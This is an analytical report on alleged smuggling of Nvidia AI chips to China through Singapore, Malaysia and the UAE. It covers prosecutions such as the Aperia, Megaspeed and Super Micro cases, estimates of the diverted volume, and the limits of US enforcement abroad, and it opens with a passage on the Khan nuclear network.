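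Malaysia lacked both an export control law and information about the network. If it had adopted the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists in 2001, SCOPE would have needed a licence for its casings, whatever its managers believed. But the firm would have applied for one only if someone there had recognised that the casings needed it, and a catch-all control would not have applied to managers who suspected nothing. The law would have helped more against Tahir and Tinner, whom police could have charged once the tip came. Malaysia did open an investigation within days of the tip and briefed its prime minister. It later detained Tahir under a security law that allowed detention without trial. Its police seem to have been willing to move against a foreign middleman, though the inquiry into a well-connected local company was a harder test.

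Dubai's lack of an export control law is hard to separate from its unwillingness to act, because the government had years of warnings and chose not to legislate. Even if the law it passed in 2007 had been in force in 2003, it might not have stopped Tahir's containers. Libya has a large oil industry, so he could have declared the parts as oilfield equipment, and an inspector who opened a box would have seen aluminium fittings that Malaysia's nuclear experts could not identify. Customs needed the information that London and Washington already had to be able to pick out those five containers.

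Dubai could act on such information without an export law. In April 2004, more than three years before the new law, the UAE froze SMB's accounts while conducting its own investigation of Tahir. But Bush had by then publicly named the company, and doing nothing would have been embarrassing. It is much less certain that Dubai would have quietly held a shipment in 2002, and the agencies had reason to fear that a customs officer who took bribes might warn the network. The closest test is the alleged American request over the switches, but nobody has shown that Washington made it.

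## How AI chips have reached China through Singapore, Malaysia and the UAE

Most of the evidence on the Khan network came out after governments had shut it down, but most of the AI chip cases are still in progress. The public record on them therefore consists largely of official statements and charges that prosecutors have yet to prove. A guilty plea establishes only what the person who made it did. In most of these cases, a company told its supplier that it or a named customer would use the servers, which allegedly went to somebody else.

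### From Singapore to Malaysia

On 27 February 2025 prosecutors in Singapore charged three men over purchases of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Two of them, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, were the chief executive and head of sales of the Aperia Group, a set of Singapore technology companies. Prosecutors accused them of telling suppliers that the servers would go only to authorised end users. They accused the third man, a Chinese national named Li Ming, of falsely naming a separate company he controlled, Luxuriate Your Life, as the end user. The transactions were worth about $390 million, according to reports from the court.

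Preliminary investigations found that Dell and Super Micro servers had gone to companies in Singapore, which exported them to Malaysia (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* (Hess, 2026) describes the alleged scheme as rerouting the servers to China, but Singapore's government has publicly traced them only as far as Malaysia.

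Singapore has since widened the case. It charged Jenny Lim, Aperia's former chief financial officer, and in July 2026 it charged Luxuriate Your Life and three Aperia companies. In mid-November it charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, with 41 offences concerning 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). At eight chips per server, a common design, that would be about 7,300 chips. *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) reports that police have also barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Wei pleaded not guilty in July, and the charges against all five people remain allegations.

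Tan links the start of the case to an American inquiry into whether DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had bought restricted chips through third parties in places such as Singapore, but Singapore's government says that no foreign request prompted its investigation. Both could be true, since publicity about DeepSeek may have drawn attention to Singapore's resellers without any formal request from Washington.

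### Why Singapore charged fraud

The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains that Singapore does not enforce export controls imposed unilaterally by another country, but expects companies to take them into account and will act against those that use fraud to evade them. Under this policy, a trader who sends a server to Malaysia, or even to China, commits no offence in Singapore merely by breaking an American rule, but could commit one by lying to Dell or Super Micro about who will use the server.

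A supplier can be liable under American law if it knows a server is going on to China, so a buyer who lies about the destination can obtain a server that the supplier would otherwise have refused to sell. In Singapore, fraud by false representation carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as a wilful export violation in the United States.

A prosecutor who charges fraud does not have to show that the chips were on a control list or that they reached China, but does have to show that the buyer's statement was untrue. That usually means finding out where the servers went after they left Singapore. The ministry said that the police in the Megaspeed investigation could not rely on what companies had declared in Singapore and needed records from the countries at both ends of the route.

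Singapore's approach also depends on the supplier asking who will use a server. If the supplier never asked, or if the buyer openly said that it meant to resell to anyone who paid, there might be no lie to prosecute. The charge becomes more awkward if some of the supplier's own employees knew the truth, as American and Taiwanese prosecutors now allege of people at Super Micro.

### Billed to Singapore, shipped elsewhere

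In the quarter to October 2024, Nvidia billed 22 per cent of its sales to customers in Singapore, more than to customers in any other country except the United States. This made Singapore look like the centre of a large illicit trade, but in February 2025 Tan See Leng, then a trade minister, told Parliament that the products Nvidia physically delivered there were worth less than 1 per cent of its overall revenue.

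The two figures measure different things. A company with data centres in several countries may place all its orders through one regional office. If an office in Singapore buys $100 million of chips for a data centre in Johor, Nvidia counts the sale under Singapore even if the servers travel straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. Nvidia wrote in its annual report for the year to January 2025 that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing and that the products almost always go elsewhere.

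So the gap is not evidence of smuggling, but the low figure for deliveries does not rule it out. Nvidia's revenue that year was about $130 billion, and 1 per cent of it is $1.3 billion, more than three times the value of the transactions in the fraud case. The minister's figure also leaves out any chips that a company in Singapore ordered for delivery to Malaysia. It may leave out chips that only passed through the port, like the servers in the Megaspeed investigation, which went through Singapore "without entering the Singapore market".

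The billing figure does show how much of the buying goes through Singapore offices. Police there can question the directors of a company that arranges a diversion and obtain its emails and bank records, even if the servers never enter the country. Customs officers can do much less because they may have nothing to inspect.

### Megaspeed

The investigation with the largest reported purchases concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose boxes of uninstalled chips had troubled Nvidia's staff. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) cites earlier reports that the company bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over the past two years. That period is hard to reconcile with the official timeline, in which Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed may have bought nearly all the chips before then or got some later from other sellers,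 or the reports may have described the period loosely. The figure covers all of Megaspeed's reported purchases, and the chips may all still be in its data centres.

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and Singapore's police and customs opened theirs in February 2025. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the next month, according to the Departments of Commerce and Justice. Commerce's request may have influenced that decision as much as anything Nvidia's own staff had seen.

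On 24 June 2025 BIS officials carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed. The American departments call it an enforcement action and say that their agents worked with Singaporean officers. But Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs calls it voluntary and says it was the first Singapore had heard of American interest in the company. Singapore's police interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, on the same day as part of their own inquiry, and they impounded her passport.

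Singapore was investigating whether companies had made false declarations when they bought servers. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether they had then gone on to another country. Police sought records from Super Micro, but the ministry says the company's cooperation was limited. Singapore asked the American authorities for help on 7 July 2025 and has repeated the request several times since that September, but says it has received little help.

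That is one government's account, and the American statement, issued four days later, did not address it. American prosecutors may have had a good reason to hold material back, since they charged a co-founder of Super Micro in March 2026 and might not have wanted evidence to circulate before then. But Singapore's inquiry clearly suffered. In February 2026 its police concluded that they had insufficient evidence against Alice Huang on the declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, let her leave and barred her from returning. Six other people under investigation have been outside Singapore since the inquiry began.

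On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). It also listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown*. The rule cites a "significant risk" that the seven companies are or will become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule does not state that any of them has diverted a chip.

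A listing needs far less proof than a conviction, and neither the United States nor Singapore had charged Megaspeed by late November. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore was still looking at whether the company had broken Singaporean law, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

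Megaspeed says it obeys American export controls. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could be strong evidence of whether Megaspeed complies if the firm matched every serial number to Nvidia's sales records and let outsiders check the result, but a simple total would prove much less.

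Nvidia has said it found no evidence that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, diverted chips to China. This assurance deserves limited weight because Nvidia has a commercial interest in its sales to Megaspeed. Shipping records and independent inspections of the data centres would be better evidence of where the chips went.

Malaysia may have the most useful records, because if chips imported by SpeedMatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, did go on to China, they must have left Malaysia, with or without an honest declaration. Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November that it was working with customs to find out whether SpeedMatrix had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Singapore's police had begun investigating the same question 21 months earlier.

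### Two small companies in the United States

In two American cases from 2025, prosecutors allege that small companies bought chips in the United States and sent them to China through South-East Asia. The sums are far smaller than in the Singapore cases, but the allegations about individual shipments are more detailed.

The California case concerns ALX Solutions, which was founded soon after the first chip controls in October 2022. In August 2025 federal prosecutors charged two people with using the company to send tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips, including H100s, to China without licences. ALX sent about twenty shipments to freight firms in Singapore and Malaysia, but companies in Hong Kong and mainland China paid for them, one of which sent $1 million in January 2024.

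ALX had also bought Super Micro products on a $28.4 million invoice that named a customer in Singapore. According to prosecutors, the customer did not exist at the address it had given, and an American export officer in Singapore could not confirm that the goods had arrived. The officer's check probably gave investigators good evidence, but it came after the chips had gone.

In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with buying chips through Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that despite its name had never taken part in a property deal. They allegedly sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025, and received $3.89 million from China to pay for the scheme. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

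A supplier or a bank could have noticed an estate agency buying AI chips, which is much like the small bakery in BIS's list of warning signs. ALX's bank account also showed a mismatch between its customers and the companies that paid it. Customs officers in Port Klang would have seen only a crate of American computer parts addressed to a freight company.

### The Super Micro servers

A far larger American case involves people connected to Super Micro, a major manufacturer. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced charges in March against Steven Chang, Willy Sun and Wally Liaw, who co-founded the manufacturer. Prosecutors allege that they conspired to send servers assembled in the United States to China through a South-East Asian company that the indictment does not name. That company allegedly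 posed as the end user of the servers, which contained Nvidia's H200 chips and B200 chips from its newer Blackwell generation.

The usual figure of $2.5 billion is the total that prosecutors say the South-East Asian company, a suspected front, spent on Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025. They say that servers worth about $510 million went on to China during a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The rest may have gone there too, but a jury has yet to decide how much was diverted.

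Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer", has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The counts include conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. The plea is strong evidence of a conspiracy to send servers to China, because Sun admitted joining one, but it does not prove what Liaw knew or did.

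Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His trial was due in November 2026 but will now start in March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Patel attributes the delay to a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro that may matter to Liaw's defence. Chang was a fugitive when the Justice Department announced the charges.

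On 24 August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over illegal exports of Super Micro servers to China, according to CNA's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026). Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that the nine include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees, and that they allegedly helped forge documents to cover up the exports.

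If these charges hold up, they weaken the assumption that a seller will question its buyers honestly. The controls rely on the seller to check the end user before the goods leave, and Singapore's fraud charges treat the seller as the victim. But a dishonest employee of the seller can defeat that check and tell the buyer which answers will pass. A company can still be the victim of its own staff, and prosecutors have charged individuals, not Super Micro or Nvidia.

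### A network inside the United States

The network that the Justice Department said it had shut down in December 2025 did much of its work before the chips left the United States. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty that October in what the department called Operation Gatekeeper. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Hsu falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them.

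Prosecutors charged two other men in the same operation. They alleged that one of them worked with intermediaries who bought chips by saying the chips were for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a company that did not exist. Investigators seized more than $50 million of hardware and cash.

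No hub's government could have prevented this. American police could investigate the false statements, search the warehouses and arrest many of the people involved without another government's permission. That is probably why this case produced guilty pleas before the Singapore cases reached trial. Yet the defendants kept going for about eight months. Full legal power over the place where smugglers pack their goods helps a great deal, but police still have to find the right warehouse.

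### What is known about the UAE

As far as prosecutors have disclosed, none of the shipments described so far went through the UAE, and none of the seven companies that BIS listed in November is there. One public claim of physical diversion came in January 2025, when Reuters quoted an unnamed person who said organised smugglers were sending AI chips to China from countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. The claim included no company, quantity or shipment that anyone could check. It justifies investigation, but it is much weaker evidence than an indictment backed by invoices.

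The prosecutions described here may point to South-East Asia because the American licence requirement for the UAE is about three years older than the one for Singapore and Malaysia. A diverter who could choose would have preferred a country where nobody had to give BIS the buyer's name. Another possible explanation is that chips have also moved through Dubai, but investigators have not found them or have not said so. Dubai's long record as a hub for other controlled goods makes that plausible but does not show that it has happened.

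The UAE already had a licence requirement, so its absence from the five countries that BIS singled out in November does not show that it was free of chip diversion.

G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, raises a separate concern. In January 2024 the chairman of the House select committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting G42, citing its links to Chinese companies, including some with military ties. G42 denied wrongdoing and said it was removing Chinese equipment from its systems. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April, and the US government has since approved large chip sales to it.

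American critics feared that G42 might share technology with Chinese partners or let them use its computers, which could happen without any chips leaving Abu Dhabi. A licence can address this risk by setting conditions on who may use the chips and who may enter the building that houses them. Smuggling through Dubai is a separate risk, so evidence about G42's partners should not be used to judge it, and a clean record at the port of Jebel Ali would not settle the doubts about G42.

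### Where each route could have been stopped

The cases differ in where the first alleged offence took place and in who had the power to hold the goods.

| Case | First alleged offence | Who could have held the goods |
|---|---|---|
| Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life | False statement to a supplier about the end user | Customs in the country of origin, Singapore or Malaysia |
| Megaspeed | Possible false declaration in Singapore; no charges | Customs in the country of origin, Singapore or Malaysia |
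| ALX Solutions | Export from the United States without a licence | US customs, then customs in Singapore or Malaysia |
| Janford Realtor | Export from the United States without a licence | US customs, then customs in Malaysia or Thailand |
| Super Micro | Sale to a false end user | US customs, then customs in the front company's country |
| Operation Gatekeeper | False statements to suppliers inside the United States | US police and customs |

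In the American cases, the exporters allegedly knew that the chips would go on to China, so the alleged crime was complete, or nearly so, while the goods were still in the United States. American officers could therefore have seized the crates at the port of departure, and in Florida they did stop two consignments. But the papers falsely showed a permitted destination, and only the exporters and their customers knew this.

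Singapore's officers were in a weaker position. They could open a box in transit, but its contents and destination would have matched the documents. The alleged lie was in what the buyer had told Dell or Super Micro, and the shipment would have broken no Singaporean export rule. The police could act once they had obtained the correspondence, as they did for Aperia, but by then the servers were in Malaysia or beyond.

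The suppliers had a better chance of stopping the diversion than either customs service. Dell and Super Micro held the end-user statements and could have refused the sale, or visited the site and compared serial numbers before shipping the next batch. A licence requirement like November's would have given BIS the same opportunity. Prosecutors allege that dummy servers and dishonest employees were involved, so either check might have failed.

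On several of these routes, Malaysia was the last place where a government outside China could have detained the goods. Malaysian officers would have needed legal grounds to do so, but the country only began requiring permits for re-exports of American AI chips in July 2025, after most of the alleged shipments. They would also have needed to know which shipments to inspect, and others held information that could have helped them. ALX's bank had records of who was paying, Super Micro had the names of the declared end users, and American investigators had suspected Megaspeed since 2024. Malaysian prosecutors brought none of the charges described here.

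## How many AI chips are diverted

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the total from the known part of the trade. They can add up the chips in known cases and divide by the share of smuggling they think investigators discover. If investigators have found 100,000 chips and usually find one in four, the total is 400,000. Researchers can also multiply the number of sellers in China by the number of chips a typical seller handles in a year. Both methods rely on at least one guess, and a different guess can change the total by hundreds of thousands of chips.

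### Seventy sellers

When large-scale smuggling had hardly begun, CNAS (2023) guessed that only hundreds, or perhaps the low thousands, of controlled chips would reach China that year. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) puts the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.

Most of that estimate comes from small resellers. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers in China advertising banned chips and had made contact with 25 of them, so Grunewald and Fist assumed there were 38 to 150. They assumed each sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The low ends of both ranges give about 7,800 chips a year, and the high ends give 1.8 million. Middle values of 75 sellers and 130 chips a month give about 117,000 a year, near the published median.

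The range spans a factor of four for the number of sellers and almost sixty for sales per seller, so the estimate depends mostly on a guess about sales per seller. In the news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected, sellers averaged only about 200 chips a year. They used that average as the bottom of their range because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. That seems reasonable, but applying the average to the same 75 sellers would give about 15,000 chips a year.

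The model also includes cloud companies that buy chips openly, keep some and send the rest to China. Grunewald and Fist assumed between one and ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting at least 40 per cent of them. This could add nearly a million chips, but they gave it only a 20 per cent chance of happening alongside the small resellers, so it mainly raises the top of the range. If prosecutors are right that the Super Micro servers went through one large front company, their 20 per cent estimate was too low.

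In July 2025 the Financial Times estimated that distributors in three Chinese provinces had sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in three months. Its story, republished as *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, drew on contracts and on people who knew about the deals. Multiplying the estimate by four to get a yearly figure would be risky, because during those months the United States had also blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. This gave buyers another reason to turn to smugglers.

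### The newest estimate

The latest full estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, and the older A100 as about a third of one. The median estimate for the number of actual chips is about 466,000.

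Epoch AI starts from a list of alleged cases that adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case makes up half of this, and Megaspeed, which denies smuggling, almost two-fifths. To allow for false or exaggerated claims, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between zero and 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips.

A rough calculation shows that the estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Three-quarters of the Super Micro total, half of the Megaspeed total and all the other cases come to about 190,000. Epoch AI's middle guess is that reports are 80 per cent accurate, which reduces this to about 150,000. Its middle guess for the share of smuggling that comes to light is a quarter, which puts the true total at about 600,000. If the share is 80 per cent, the total is only 190,000, and if it is 10 per cent, the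 total is 1.5 million. Epoch AI's full model of these cases gives almost the same range, with a median of 530,000.

The detection rate accounts for nearly all of the range, and nobody has measured it for chips. Epoch AI drew on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where the rates were 25 and 33 per cent. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments.

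Epoch AI made a second estimate from the number of sellers in China, using the CNAS range for 2024 and a wider one for 2025, and got a median of 700,000. It then averaged the two results, which narrowed the range. That narrowing is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. Both methods rely on some of the same cases, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

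ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. Its median for 2025 alone rose by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000, when one new case, the Super Micro charges, became public.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 17,000 to 770,000 |
| Financial Times | Three months of 2025 | Over $1 billion of sales | None given |
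| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist, and Epoch AI used their assumptions about sellers. If a typical seller handles far fewer chips than Grunewald and Fist assumed, all three estimates are too high.

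### Court cases, listings and customs records

Proven cases set a minimum for the number of diverted chips, because undetected smuggling can only add to it. But few of the cases on Epoch AI's list are proven. Hao Global's guilty plea covers 1,776 chips that investigators believe reached China. Prosecutors say $510 million of Super Micro servers went on to China, about a fifth of that case's total. Counting only that fifth and leaving out Megaspeed reduces the total on Epoch AI's list from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 59,000. Court cases also lag behind events, so they provide very little evidence yet about smuggling in 2026.

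The Megaspeed figure is based on an audit in which Nvidia found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had reportedly imported. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses. Nvidia has not said how many it found in those warehouses. If Nvidia is right, the rough sum of 600,000 falls to about 430,000. But Grunewald also cites a report in The Information, based on two people's accounts, that shipments worth at least $7.5 billion took about 240,000 banned chips into China. Some of those may also be Megaspeed's chips.

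Resale listings exist because selling the chips is not illegal in China. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings on three Chinese websites, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implies roughly 100,000 chips in all. The listings are good evidence that a market exists, but this total is a poor estimate of its size. Some listings were probably fake, and different sellers may have advertised the same chips. However, companies that want thousands of chips usually negotiate directly with a supplier, so their purchases would not appear in the listings.

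Customs records avoid some of these problems. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Smuggling would explain the gap well, since traders have more reason to hide banned servers from Malaysian officials than from Chinese ones. At the average price in the Super Micro case, about $31,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 chips.

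But two countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling. Importing countries usually record where a good was made, while exporting countries record where they think it is going. A server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could count as Malaysian in China's figures and as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's. Some of the missing servers may also contain no AI chips. The method can also miss smuggling. Some sellers told reporters that they label their shipments as tea or toys.

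Counts of documented shipments are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. It also found 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought. The Financial Times found three months of sales worth more than seventy times as much as those 50 shipments. C4ADS acknowledges that its count almost certainly understates the trade.

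Adding all these figures together could count the same chips more than once. One server could appear in an indictment of its exporter, in the gap between Malaysian and Chinese customs records, and in the sales that the Financial Times counted. Epoch AI lists five cases as evidence of both diversion and resale, and it cannot tell how many of the $1 billion of chips counted by the newspaper were also in the Super Micro shipments. It therefore treats diversion and resale as two measurements of the same trade.

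### From chips to a share of China's computing

If 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, they would make up about 33 per cent of the computing power inside China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers had lawfully imported about 460,000 H100-equivalents and that Chinese chip companies had supplied another 904,000. Adding the smuggled chips brings the total to about 2.02 million. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips give shares of 18 and 54 per cent.

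Chinese companies also rent about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad, according to ChinaTalk, though this is its least certain figure. Including these chips lowers the smuggled share of the total to 22 per cent but raises the share that depends on American chips the United States did not want China to have.

The sum assumes that all the chips still work, that the two sources cover roughly the same period, and that Huawei's chips perform as advertised. It also assumes that arithmetic speed is the right measure. The H20 scores only about 0.15 H100-equivalents, but its large memory bandwidth makes it very good at running trained models. Smuggled chips therefore matter more for training than for running models. For 2024, Grunewald and Fist estimate that they made up 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired that year and 6 per cent of its capacity for running models.

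On 30 April 2026, Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its data on who owns the world's AI chips. Repeating the calculation with later data and adding smuggled chips to the total would therefore count them twice.

### A $3 million server

According to Grunewald and Fist, smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more in China than the same chips did in the United States and arrived within weeks. The low prices and quick delivery suggest that smugglers were meeting most of the demand, which fits the larger estimates better than the smaller ones.

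Prices have since risen steeply. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost 4 million yuan (about $560,000) around December 2025 and more than twice that by June, according to TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. In late November, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price.

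The price of B300 servers in China seems to have risen both because buyers want more and because sellers have less. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) summarises a South China Morning Post report in which resellers in Shenzhen said that B300 servers had sold out. The cost of renting a B300 in China has risen by nearly 10 per cent since mid-November, when BIS issued its rule on remote access. In the United States the hourly rent fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19 in late November, so there is no worldwide shortage. The $3 million figure calls for some caution, because it is an asking price for a server that nobody has in stock rather than the price of a completed sale.

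These prices also make smuggling more tempting. A smuggler who buys servers for $550,000 each and sells them for $3.3 million could lose five out of every six and still break even, leaving aside freight, bribes and the risk of prison. At December 2025 prices, the smuggler could hardly have afforded to lose any. Such scarcity is unlikely to last unless enforcement stays strict.

Lawful sales could reduce demand for smuggled chips. Epoch AI notes that this demand seemed to ease in July 2025, when Washington allowed H20 sales again, although Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. The H200 sales that the United States has allowed since December 2025 have been too small to have much effect. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new policy. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so 40,000 of them equal about 6 per cent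 of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips.

Buyers have also been bidding up chips much weaker than the H200. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June that servers with the five-year-old A100 had tripled in price to as much as $82,000, which suggests that lawful H200s were hard to get.

### Rare for Nvidia, common in China

Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 diverted H100-equivalents is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so nearly all of Nvidia's chips could have gone where they were supposed to. But the diverted chips make up about a third of the computing power inside China. That share is the relevant one for judging what Huang and Sacks said, because they were answering people who worried about what China could do with American chips.

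The true share could be much lower. If smugglers had only ever moved the 59,000 H100-equivalents in the strict count of alleged cases, those chips would make up 4 per cent of China's computing. But that would require Nvidia to be right about Megaspeed, four-fifths of the Super Micro servers to have stayed outside China, and investigators to have missed nobody. The last condition is very hard to believe, and the customs gap is evidence against it that does not depend on a guess about how much smuggling is detected.

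Still, smuggling has not made the controls pointless. It is unlikely to supply the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to close most of the gap with the largest American cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The trade may also have shrunk since the period these estimates cover. None of them covers 2026, when prices in China rose about sixfold and Shenzhen's resellers ran out of B300 servers.

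## How far US agencies can detect and punish diversion abroad

Epoch AI's estimate assumes that about a quarter of chip smuggling is discovered. Raising that share depends partly on how many people the United States has looking for missing goods abroad, and it has very few.

### Eleven officers or twenty-five

BIS's enforcement unit has 299 positions and $122 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), the bureau head's testimony to Congress in July. Its budget is less than a quarter of the value of the Super Micro servers that prosecutors say went to China during a few weeks of 2025, and the unit must also police machine tools, firearms, aircraft parts and every other dual-use good. Kessler asked for $301 million and 669 positions, saying officials had more cases and leads than they could handle.

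An agency asking for money will naturally stress how little it has, and Congress does not always grant the full request. The Bureau of Industry and Security requested $303 million for the whole bureau for fiscal 2026 (*BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025) and received $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

Only a small part of this staff works abroad. Kessler counted 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas and wanted 65. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists eleven export control officers, the agents who carry out most end-use checks, in nine cities. The numbers may differ because the list is out of date or because Kessler counted other kinds of staff. The list shows one officer in Singapore covering Singapore, Malaysia and Australia, and one in Dubai covering the UAE, Israel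 and Malta. Singapore and Port Klang alone handled nearly 60 million TEU of containers in 2025.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, and its export control officers did about 88 per cent of them, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. That is an average of nearly 150 checks per officer if there were 11 officers, or about 65 if there were 25. Other officials did the rest, including some from the International Trade Administration, whose main job is to promote American exports. In a study of firearms exports, Congress's audit office, GAO, warned that BIS had given these officials no guidance and could not be sure that they were qualified or impartial.

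### How officials arrange a check

A check begins in the United States, where a specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments. Suppose the specialist picks a Malaysian company that has received ten AI servers. Once a supervisor approves, the specialist notifies the company, the Malaysian government or both, and the officer in Singapore works with the American embassy to set a date. The officer then visits the site, looks for the servers, asks how the company uses them and writes a report. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which describes this process, lists three ratings: "favorable" if the company is complying, "unfavorable" if there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" if the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because nobody could find the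 company.

The officer has no power to enter a building abroad, so the company must agree to the visit. It may have agreed in advance, because BIS can make checks a condition of a licence. Whether the host government must also consent depends on its law and on any arrangement with Washington. China's commerce ministry takes part in checks there under an understanding from 2004. Singapore was evidently less involved in the check on Megaspeed in June 2025, since its government says it had not previously heard of American interest in the company.

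A refusal does not prove diversion, but BIS can respond by putting the company on its Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose good faith American officials could not confirm. Exporters can then no longer use licence exceptions for that company, and must get a signed statement from it before shipping controlled goods that need no licence. This is milder than the Entity List because the company can still buy.

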